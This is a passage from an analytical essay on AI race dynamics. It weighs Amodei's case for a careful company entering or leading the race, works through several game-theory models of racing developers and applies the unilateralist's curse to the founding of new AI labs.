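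In the same announcement he called a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model "substantial". He was talking about the commercial cost, but Anthropic also expected to use those weeks to improve security and alignment. If six weeks are valuable for safety, an entrant that brings powerful AI forward by six weeks takes away something valuable. A defender can answer that extra time is more useful now than it used to be. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones. On this view, an early entrant that sped everyone up took away only months that were of little use for safety. That may be right for laboratory research, but legislation and international agreements also take time, and those months could have been used to work on them.

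Defenders make d large by comparing the careful company with a much worse winner. Amodei claims in his September essay that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". By his own figures, though, if one American company dropped out, the next would usually still be ahead of China. An authoritarian winner is the right comparison if all the democratic companies stop. If a single company stays out, its replacement is more likely to be another American company with similar engineers and a similar safety policy, so d is smaller.

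In principle, "it will be built anyway" can support entry without implying that one more careful company changes little, because it can still matter who builds AI. But Amodei thinks AI is inevitable because many developers can make it, and this affects every term in the formula. If twenty equally capable developers compete, each has a 5 percent chance of winning. An entrant that is 10 points safer than the rest then lowers the total risk by half a point. If it adds only a tenth of a point by speeding up such a crowded field, entry is still right, but the benefit is small. And if others can build AI nearly as fast when a careful company abstains, they can also build it soon after a careful company succeeds. If that cuts d from 10 points to 2, the entrant only breaks even.

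The inevitability premise therefore gives little support to a company that hopes to help by winning, unless a short lead would give it some lasting control over what everyone else does. It gives much more support to a company that hopes rivals will copy its good practices. Copying can lower the risk from all twenty developers at once, so g needn't shrink as the field grows. Amodei emphasizes this effect, saying Anthropic set out to reduce the risk from everyone's models and not just its own.

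But a company with enough influence to change its rivals' safety practices probably affects their speed too. Those rivals compete with it for recruits and customers, so they watch its products as closely as its policies. Whether they have copied its safety practices is an empirical question. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's approach induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he considers those practices woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei admits.

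An argument that justifies entering the field may not justify leading it. Suppose that a company at the very front would remove 2 points of risk by setting an example and add 1.5 by speeding up the race, while the same company a few months behind would remove 1.5 and add 0.5. It would lower the total risk by 0.5 points at the front and by 1 point from a few months behind.

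## Game-theory models of racing developers

A founder who uses the entry formula has to guess how much danger her company will add by making its rivals hurry. Game theory can help with this guess. The modeller writes down what each developer wants and what it can do, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. Nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, so the models can't give the real level of danger, but they can show why developers who all fear a disaster might race anyway, and when a developer in front can be careful without losing the race.

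### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which many later models cite, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins at a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

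Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Enmity is different from the fear that a rival is careless. When Sutskever and Brockman wrote that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", they were worried about what would happen if his AI worked. Enmity could be lower among ordinary businesses. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model, suggests that a firm may prefer a rival's win to a disaster because being first isn't a very strong advantage, or because a disaster would threaten the wider economy.

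Now suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a lead L. The lead here is a gap in capability instead of a length of time, and it uses the same scale as safety. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by dropping its own level just below s − L. It then gets about s − L, since that is the chance that its AI works. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, or s × (1 − e) on average. So it refrains from undercutting the leader when

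s × (1 − e) ≥ s − L,

which simplifies to

s ≤ L / e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of L / e, or complete safety if L / e is more than 1.

Enmity is how much each team dreads its rival's victory, and the higher it is, the fewer precautions the leader takes with a given lead. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

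Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation above uses only the second team's, because that team decides whether to undercut the leader. Even a benevolent leader gains room for precautions only if the team behind it believes the leader's victory would be tolerable. Founders who raise money and recruit staff by describing the leading company as a menace, as Musk did with DeepMind, make their own team dread the leader and so leave the leader less room to be careful.

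Lower enmity between rivals doesn't always discourage racing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models states that consider defeat by a rival as bad as nuclear war or an AI takeover, and concedes that this is probably unrealistic. If states minded defeat less, they could be more tempted to defect, because racing and losing would be less bad for them. Fear of losing can be a reason to stay out of a race, but the teams in *Racing to the precipice* are already racing and decide only how carefully to do it.

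### More teams and more information

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range and work out the equilibrium under different assumptions about how much the teams know about one another. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top.

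| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every row, the danger rises with the number of teams. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With five equally ignorant teams, each wins one time in five, so each loses less by neglecting safety than it would against a single rival.

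However, adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than risk-taking. If the range of capabilities is six times as wide, the enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team seldom wins a five-team race.

Teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and two teams that learn they are close in capability have a reason to cut safety to get ahead of each other.

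This differs from the earlier example of five well-meaning companies, where better information would have helped because the companies misjudged their rivals' safety work. The teams in *Racing to the precipice* already predict each other's safety choices correctly, so they can only learn who is ahead. Outside evaluators with access to every developer would probably reveal both the developers' safety work and who is ahead.

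### When a leader can afford to be careful

These models give some support to the case for leading. Once the lead is at least as large as the follower's enmity, the leader takes every precaution and still wins. A draft of *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) likewise finds that a team with a large advantage may be able to choose the level of safety that is best for society without losing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states choose between racing and pausing, and a race is typically the only stable outcome when their capabilities are nearly equal.

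But a new company changes the size of the lead. Suppose that one developer has a capability of 1.0, its only rival has 0.4, and the enmity is 1. The lead is 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If a third company enters with a capability of 0.8, it loses the race but cuts the lead to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent. If it enters with 1.2 instead, it wins, but the lead is again 0.2 and the chance of disaster is again 80 percent. It would make the race safer only if its capability exceeded 1.6, because its lead would then be larger than the original 0.6.

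The newcomer does less damage if it doesn't much mind losing. A newcomer with a capability of 0.8 and an enmity of one third would leave the leader's safety level unchanged at 0.6. Brockman seems to have had something like this in mind when he hoped that OpenAI would be a neutral group, but Musk's emails about DeepMind suggest a much higher enmity.

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that the encouraging results about large leads don't describe the current race. A defender of racing could answer that this is a reason to build a larger lead. But rivals can try to do the same, and these models assume the lead from the start, so they leave out any risks a developer takes to gain it.

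### Whether developers would slow down together

*Racing to the precipice* gives teams no way to agree on a slower race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, examines when two countries would both hold back. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets a smaller payoff, B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

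Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from one half to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If that is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each accelerates whatever the other does. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, where it is stable for both to hold back or for both to accelerate.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, a country gains 20 by accelerating alone, before subtracting c. When c is 10, both countries accelerate and get 50 each, though they would have got 60 each if both had held back. When c is 30, a country whose rival holds back gets 60 by also holding back and 50 by accelerating. But if its rival accelerates, the country gets 30 by accelerating too and only 10 by holding back.

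Abraham and colleagues assume, as in Grace's games, that a second racer adds no danger beyond what the first has created, but they list this among the assumptions that others could change.

They also consider a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn something from ordinary AI until then. Suppose each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, with the numbers above and a c of 10. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10 percent, holding back is stable when mutual caution earns a country at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, caution has to earn at least 10 more. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer, and it isn't obvious that caution would earn anything extra. Countries that punish a defection by accelerating forever can sometimes cooperate on easier terms, but only if they can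 detect it.

A LessWrong post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, also disputes the usual label and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. This is sensible, since the right label depends on those estimates. Executives have described something closer to a coordination game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Hassabis's answer when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too: "I think so." Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

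*Racing to Ruin* shows how companies with these preferences could still fail to stop. In the model, two companies each advance their technology until they stop for good. Further development can cause a disaster that ends both companies' profits, but a company that has stopped keeps earning from what it has already built.

If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where the proportional gain in profits from a little more technology no longer exceeds the added risk. A company left alone at that point would stop at once, so its rival can stop first without fear of falling behind. Competition still tends to push the technology further than a single company would take it, and never leaves it less advanced.

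Fudenberg and Koh then assume that news of a stop arrives late and that each company may suspect the other would not stop under any circumstances. In the case they examine, both companies would rather stop immediately if the other did. If their suspicions are strong enough, both continue until disaster strikes in every equilibrium. If their suspicions are moderate, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. Of these models, this one comes closest to supporting the charge that the argument for leading is self-defeating. As with the five well-meaning companies, the race can end in disaster even if neither company is reckless.

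### Waiting for safety to catch up

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper by the same economists, lets companies slow down and start again. In its model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, slower than the companies' top speed, and a disaster can happen only when the leading company is ahead of safety knowledge. "Pacing" means that the leading company advances no faster than safety knowledge does.

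Safety advances at a speed g, measured as a fraction of a company's top speed, so racing gives a company an extra speed of 1 − g. A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both companies race, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (α − β) than if both keep pace with safety. If the rival will race regardless, a company gains (1 − g) × α by racing too instead of keeping pace with safety. The companies' choices depend on how these two amounts compare with the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes once capability is ahead of safety.

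With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the two amounts are 0.5 and 1:

- If the hazard is below 0.5, two companies level with safety can't sustain pacing, and racing is an equilibrium.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't.

Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier, as long as the companies agree on how great the danger is. The companies in the model care only about their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the companies also counted harm to others. This is a point in favour of having safety-minded developers near the front.

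A leader that follows the pacing strategy must give up its lead. It waits or moves slowly while the follower goes at full speed, and once they are level, both keep capability in pace with safety. If capability is already too far ahead of safety, the leader prefers to keep racing, because a pause would sacrifice growth without removing the danger from what it has already built. A developer that races now, planning to use its lead to slow down near the end, could therefore prefer to keep racing when that time comes.

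In one example, a leader has a small lead over a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, its expected payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. A company that maximizes profit will therefore not slow down, even though doing so would lower its expected payoff by only 1.5 percent. A company that sincerely put safety first would presumably accept that loss, though it would gain only a short period without danger.

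Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose rivals can see a new model only when its developer releases it, six months after building it, and safety again advances at half of top speed. A company that secretly races for those six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed development before rivals can respond. At intermediate levels of danger, companies can sustain pacing only if the delay is below a certain maximum. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR, an organization that tests frontier models, could shorten the delay.

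In *Racing to Ruin*, more information usually helps because companies can respond to what they see, whereas the teams in *Racing to the precipice* choose only once. But faster detection can backfire, because each company may wait to confirm that the other has stopped when both would otherwise have stopped immediately.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

These two-company models are of little use for predicting what happens as more companies join the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In its model, when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect to lose by achieving AGI, because dropping out wouldn't protect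 them from their rivals' AI.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can improve matters in some circumstances by entering the race. This finding lends less support to entry by a private company, which needs to repay its investors and so has more reason to favour speed.

Gan tries to separate the reasons for hurrying. In the 18-month scenario described earlier, three companies race at full speed and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one rule held all three to the same research effort, set at the level that maximized their combined value, the dangerous period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. This calculation leaves out the benefit to the companies' customers, so 69 months isn't an estimate of the best pace for society.

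Gan asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a company accepts it. The measure is cumulative hazard, the risk added up over the whole period. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough, which covers the ordinary cost of waiting for future profits. A racing company demands about 8.3 percent, made up as follows:

- 0.25 percent for the cost of waiting.
- 0.5 percent because the company counts only a third of the danger it adds.
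- 7.5 percent because delay reduces its chance of winning the commercial prize.

The size of the last item is partly an assumption. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the prize's sensitivity to speed to the level that would make them do so. The calculation does show that the other two motives are too weak to produce such a fast race.

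The two forces that push the companies beyond the common pace also reinforce each other. If arriving early no longer improved a company's chance of the prize, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If the prize remained but each company counted all the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33 percent. The second case roughly describes three companies that sincerely worry about safety but still want to win. Their concern would more than halve the risk, but the risk would still be more than five times as high as under the common rule.

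When Gan lowers the danger of a full-speed race from 75 to 25 percent, the prize's share of the extra risk falls from 65 to 44 percent. Each share is an average over the two possible orders of removing the two forces.

The risk also depends heavily on the number of companies. With two, the risk is 53 percent and the dangerous period lasts about 28 months. A third company raises the risk to 75 percent, and a fourth raises it to 81 percent.

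Each of the three companies in this example contributes a third of the total hazard. If the third company's research were perfectly safe but the other two kept racing as fast as before, the risk would be roughly 60 percent. That is lower than 75 percent but still higher than the 53 percent with two companies. Even a perfectly safe entrant would raise the risk by making its rivals hurry, unless they also became safer.

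Copying would reduce the risk, but companies would respond to the lower danger by racing faster, which would cancel some of the gain. If safety research became 25 percent more productive at every company, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but only to 66 percent once the companies sped up. In Gan's examples with more productive safety research, the faster race cancels about a quarter to a third of the gain. A founder who hopes to make everyone safer should therefore lower their estimate of g, the risk removed by copying, to account for the extra speed.

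One company can also reduce the risk only so much by slowing down. If it almost stops capability research, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. Gan emphasizes that this is only 27 percent of the benefit of a common rule. It is still a large reduction for one company to achieve, though the company would probably lose the prize. If it cut research to 10 percent instead of nearly zero, the risk would fall only to 68 percent.

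If companies published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead of the others, so they would all slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. This is a justification for OpenAI's early promise of openness that its founders don't seem to have considered. Sutskever's plan to share less as AI came closer would have removed the benefit when it mattered most. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

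The results depend heavily on the scenario. In Gan's model, the assumed level of research can't be an equilibrium if the dangerous period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. The model also fixes each company's safety effort, so no company can respond to danger by moving chips from capability to safety.

### Developers who are wrong about themselves

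None of these models allows for a developer that overestimates how careful it is. In *Racing to the precipice*, the safety level a team chooses is its true chance of avoiding disaster. The companies in Gan's model differ in speed but not in how well their precautions work. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same risks, and leave differing perceptions for later work. The companies in *Racing to Ruin* judge themselves accurately, though they may doubt each other.

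The simplest effect of such a mistake is that the winner is more dangerous than it thinks. If a leader believes its safety level is 0.6 but the true level is 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60 percent, not the 40 percent it expects. The mistake can also start a race that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

When two teams have an enmity of 0, each is as happy for the other to succeed as to succeed itself, so in the original model the leader takes every precaution. The result changes if the second team believes that the leader's precautions are only half as effective as they really are, while its own work as intended. If the lead is again 0.3 and the leader chooses safety level s, the second team values letting the leader win at s / 2 and undercutting it at s − 0.3. It refrains from undercutting only if s is at most 0.6. A leader that knows this and wants to win has to accept a 40 percent chance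 of disaster, even though the teams have the same goals and the leader's precautions are as good as it believes.

Distrust therefore has the same effect as enmity. In this example, it reduces safety as much as an enmity of 0.5 would between teams that judged each other correctly. If the teams also had an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level would fall further, from 0.6 to 0.4. A founder who sincerely has nothing against his rivals, but doubts that they are careful enough, can make the race as dangerous as if he were hostile to them.

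## The unilateralist's curse in starting a new developer

The race models take the number of developers as given, but each developer exists because somebody chose to found it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a reason to expect that too many developers will be founded, even by people who mean well.

The unilateralist's curse can arise when any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. All of them want only the common good, and each would take the step only if she thought it would do more good than harm. But they judge its value separately, and everyone makes some error. If the step is harmful, one person who overestimates its value badly enough will take it, even if the others rightly decide against it.

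In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two because he thought a few rabbits "could do little harm". They went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

### How one optimist decides for everyone

In the model, each person's estimate is the act's true value V plus a random error. If F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x, and N people can act, the chance that somebody takes a harmful step is

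1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A person acts if her error is larger than 1, which happens 16 percent of the time. With five people, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42 percent, so somebody acts 58 percent of the time. With ten people, somebody acts 82 percent of the time.

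Each of these people is as likely to guess too low as too high, but the highest of five estimates exceeds the truth by about 1.2 on average, and the highest of ten by about 1.5. The same problem at auctions is called the winner's curse, because the bidder who values the item most highly wins it and has probably paid too much.

The table applies the formula to other true values. The last column multiplies the harm by the chance that one of five people causes it.

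| True value | 1 person | 5 people | 10 people | Average harm with 5 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 46% | 95% | 99.8% | 0.10 |
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 98% | 0.42 |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% | 0.58 |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 21% | 0.22 |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.02 |

The curse does the most damage when an act is moderately bad. Somebody nearly always does a barely harmful act, but little is lost, and hardly anyone misjudges a terrible act badly enough to do it. The curse doesn't affect good acts. If an act's true value is +1, the chance that all five people fail to do it is about one in 10,000.

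### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who act for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough that the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways of doing this.

One remedy is to deliberate together. If the five people in the example pooled what they knew and acted on the average of their estimates, the chance of a mistake would fall from 58 percent to about 1 percent. But talking takes time, some information is too dangerous to share, and people often still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

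Another remedy is for each person to correct for being the one who acts. Before going ahead, she asks what the act is probably worth if everybody else thinks less of it than she does. In the paper's example, the true values of possible acts vary around zero as widely as people's errors do. The best rule for two people is to act only on an estimate above 0.54, and for four people, above 1. With four people, this rule lowers the chance that someone carries out an act worth −1 from 50 percent to about 9 percent, but the group would miss an act worth +1 about 6 percent of the time.

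The last option is to defer to a group rule, such as a law, a custom or a vote. A person can still believe that the others are wrong, as long as she doesn't act on it. A majority vote would cut the five people's chance of a mistake to 3 percent. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would cut it to 16 percent, because only one person's error would then matter. American microbiologists did this in 1974 when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers. The moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar the following February, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

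Correcting for the curse on your own is harder than it looks, as the LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* shows. Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of five people gets a private hint that is right 75 percent of the time. One of them gets a favourable hint. She knows her choice matters only if nobody else acts. If the others would have acted on a favourable hint, then in that case all four must have received unfavourable ones, and the chance that the act is good is only about 4 percent, so she holds back. But the other four can reason the same way, and if everyone holds back regardless of their hints, she can't infer anything about the others' hints from their inaction.

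The post's solution is for people to act on a favourable hint only some of the time. With 15 people, the right frequency is about 15 percent. By the post's formulas, somebody then takes a harmful step about 43 percent of the time, down from 99 percent if everyone follows their own hint. Talking to the others is much better than guessing what they think, because a majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

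### Who could have founded a developer

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programs could have reached the frontier, which takes a lot of money and researchers whom others want to join. But the curse would apply even if only ten people could each have raised the money and recruited the staff.

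It is much harder to say who declined. A founder could still have asked the people around her for their reasons. A person's decision not to start a developer was evidence against starting one if they thought it would be dangerous, but not if they expected the company to fail or liked working at Google. In 2015, even Musk gave DeepMind only about a one-in-ten chance of success within a few years. Many capable people probably stayed out because they thought AGI was far away, so their restraint was little evidence about whether founding OpenAI would be harmful.

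The evidence was easier to interpret by July 2023, when Musk announced xAI. He had already signed the open letter calling for a slowdown, so he had a public list of other people who thought AI was moving too fast. Most of them couldn't have founded a frontier developer, but they could judge whether another one was a good idea.

Asking only those who could found a developer would also bias the answer. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't take an action because they decided earlier that it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. A student who decided in 2010 that advanced AI was too dangerous to build, and became a doctor instead, wasn't a potential founder in 2021. The potential founders are mostly people who have spent their careers building AI.

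Other people's restraint is not always wise. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) presents a mathematical model of people who repeatedly choose between actions while observing everyone else's choices. Even when all of them are rational, they can agree on the wrong action and stay with it, because each takes the others' agreement as evidence. If nobody else will start a careful developer, a potential founder has a reason to hesitate, but she may also have noticed something the others missed.

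### Errors about oneself

In the original model, the act has the same value whoever does it. The argument for leading in order to be safe assumes instead that a company's effect on the risk depends on who runs it. A founder therefore has to estimate her own trustworthiness as well as the state of the field, and she can be wrong about either.

Suppose five potential founders would each in fact raise the total risk by 1 percentage point. Each judges everything correctly except how much her own care would lower the risk, which she misjudges with a standard deviation of 1 point. As before, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of them founds a company. Those who do have overestimated the effect of their own care by about 1.5 points on average, even though the five as a group have no tendency to overestimate it. If each company has a 25 percent chance of winning, its founder has overestimated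 d, the extra safety of her own victory, by about 6 points on average.

This selection also favours people who are more careful. Suppose potential founders differ in how careful they are, so that their true effects average a harm of 1 point and vary as widely as their errors in estimating them. About a quarter of them then found companies. On average, these founders expect to lower the risk by 0.8 points but actually raise it by about 0.1. They are more careful than the people who held back, but less careful than they think. If most people also overrate themselves, as psychologists have often found, the founders' average error is larger.

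A founder's sincere belief that she is unusually responsible is weak evidence that she is, because people without that belief had no reason to start a company for safety's sake. Yet the argument for racing can depend heavily on this belief. A commenter on a forum post about *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, argues that Anthropic can justify continuing to race even if the chance of doom is well above zero, as long as it assumes that it has better alignment techniques than its competitors and cares more about alignment. He thinks it has good reasons to assume this. Perhaps it does, but every founder who worried about safety would have started from a similar assumption.

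Colleagues' opinions are less affected by this kind of selection. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, a question he was badly placed to answer alone.

### How founding a company differs from the model

Founders act in public and one after another, which should help later founders, who can see what earlier ones did and ask them how it turned out. But the first to act may be especially unreliable. *Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers* (2023) models people who gather evidence until they are confident enough to decide. When their evidence overlaps, people who reach the wrong decision are more likely to be the first to decide than people who reach the right one.

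Starting one developer also changes the value of starting the next. Suppose that starting OpenAI in 2015 to challenge Google raised the total risk by 1 point, partly because the company turned out to be less careful than its founders had hoped. A more careful third developer might then lower the risk by half a point. Its founders would be right to start it, but the risk would still be half a point higher than if nobody had started either company. Amodei's test for Anthropic, whether the total risk is lower than if the company had never existed, assumes that OpenAI already exists. Anthropic could therefore pass the test even if OpenAI was started because of the unilateralist's curse.

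In the original model, a second actor does no further harm, since publishing a dangerous discovery again changes little. With developers, each new company adds to the race. If five potential founders would each raise the risk by 1 point, and their errors are the same as before, the average increase is 0.8 points, compared with 0.6 if only the first company counted. With ten founders, it is 1.6 points instead of 0.8. This weakens one of the founders' excuses, that somebody else will do it anyway. Musk testified that he would have created something like OpenAI with or without Altman. If only the first founding mattered, Altman's joining him would have made no difference. But if each company adds to the danger, a founder can't justify starting one more by saying that others will start theirs.

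Founders also gain privately, whereas everyone in the model is an altruist. Suppose that wealth and fame are worth as much to a founder as a half-point reduction in risk, so she starts her company whenever she estimates that it would raise the risk by less than half a point. If the true increase is 1 point, one such founder goes ahead 31 percent of the time, and at least one of five does so 84 percent of the time. In a footnote to an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) treat self-interest as a separate cause of bad decisions. Self-interest also makes the remedies less effective. If all five founders had this private interest, a majority vote among them would go wrong 17 percent of the time instead of 3 percent.

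The model fits attempts to stop a race better than it fits the founding of new developers. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse works in reverse when everybody has to take part and any one person can refuse. Suppose five developers are considering a joint slowdown with a true value of +1, and each judges it with the usual error. The chance that at least one refuses is 58 percent, even if all five want only the common good. So well-meaning people can start too many developers and then fail to agree on slowing down, for the same reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly predicts that even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe to build, and that the least cautious may determine the outcome.

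### Objections to conformity

Hornbein (2020), in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that a general principle of conformity would hold back progress. His examples of people who did great good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. He thinks loyalty to friends, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage people enough from acting alone. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), a blog post, likewise suggests that people may conform by instinct about as much as they should. If so, deliberately following a principle of conformity as well would correct for the curse twice.

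Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. In their 2013 draft they admit, with some embarrassment, that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They answer that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They add that in the past the curse may have usefully offset too much deference to authority, but that scientists today win prizes for originality and have little reason to hold back.

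The pressures on Hornbein's list don't seem to discourage AI founders much. Investors gave Safe Superintelligence more than $1 billion, and talented people compete to work at such companies. Hornbein's best point is that anyone who wants to stop a project should have to show the specific harm it would do. The curse shows that founders will go ahead too often if founding a developer is harmful, but it can't show whether it is harmful.

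Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Racing to the precipice*, offers a different defence of entrepreneurs in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016), published four months after OpenAI announced its founding. He accepts the argument but thinks that society often makes good use of people's errors. Most start-ups fail, and a realistic founder might never begin, yet everybody benefits from the few that succeed. Other institutions catch many of the bad ideas. For example, a chemist can reasonably put forward a promising molecule that may have side effects, because later drug trials will look for them. Armstrong warns that this protection is weakest for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and names future AI as an example of all three.

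Another objection is that deference is useless when everyone makes the same mistake. One of Hornbein's readers imagines a country where 90 percent of the people take their opinions from one guru, so the majority's opinion is no better evidence than the guru's. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) quantifies this problem for committees of AI models. If each model is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are as correlated as those of real models from different families, the majority of even an infinitely large committee would be wrong 21 to 90 percent as often as a single model.

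Shared errors also weaken the curse itself. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) considers two beliefs that are each wrong 20 percent of the time. The chance that at least one is wrong is 36 percent if the errors are independent but only 20 percent if they are fully shared. Likewise, if the five people in the earlier example all made the same error, they would take the harmful step 16 percent of the time whether they acted alone or voted. The founders of the safety-minded developers came largely from one circle of acquaintances, so a vote among them would have corrected less than the model suggests, and they would have learned more from people outside that circle.

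The last objection is that the curse matters little when an act is clearly good or clearly bad. This is true in the table, but whether an act is clearly good or bad depends on the size of people's errors. A harm of 3 points is obvious if estimates are usually within 1 point of the truth, and easy to miss if they are often wrong by 5. Estimates of a new AI company's effect are probably more like the second case, because informed people disagree too widely for all their errors to be small. Yudkowsky and Soares think that any company building superintelligence with modern methods is heading for catastrophe, whereas Amodei thinks that a careful one lowers the risk.

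### What a founder could have done

The simplest precaution was to ask for objections before starting. A founder could have sought out people who had considered a similar company and decided against it, and critics who had nothing to gain from the answer. OpenAI's founders did some of this in the wrong order. Altman wanted to hold back his public letter on regulation until the lab was under way, when the public could no longer help decide whether it should exist. The microbiologists of 1974 stopped their work before holding their discussion.

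The founder in the earlier arithmetic, who expected her company to lower the risk by 1.5 points, should also have distrusted her own estimate. Suppose that companies like hers raise the risk by 1 point on average, and that their true effects vary as much as their founders' errors in estimating them. Her best estimate is then halfway between the two figures, a reduction of a quarter of a point. She could still go ahead, but with a much smaller margin for having underestimated how her rivals would respond. Nobody knows the true average for companies like hers, however, and a founder who is confident in her project will be tempted to choose one that favors it.

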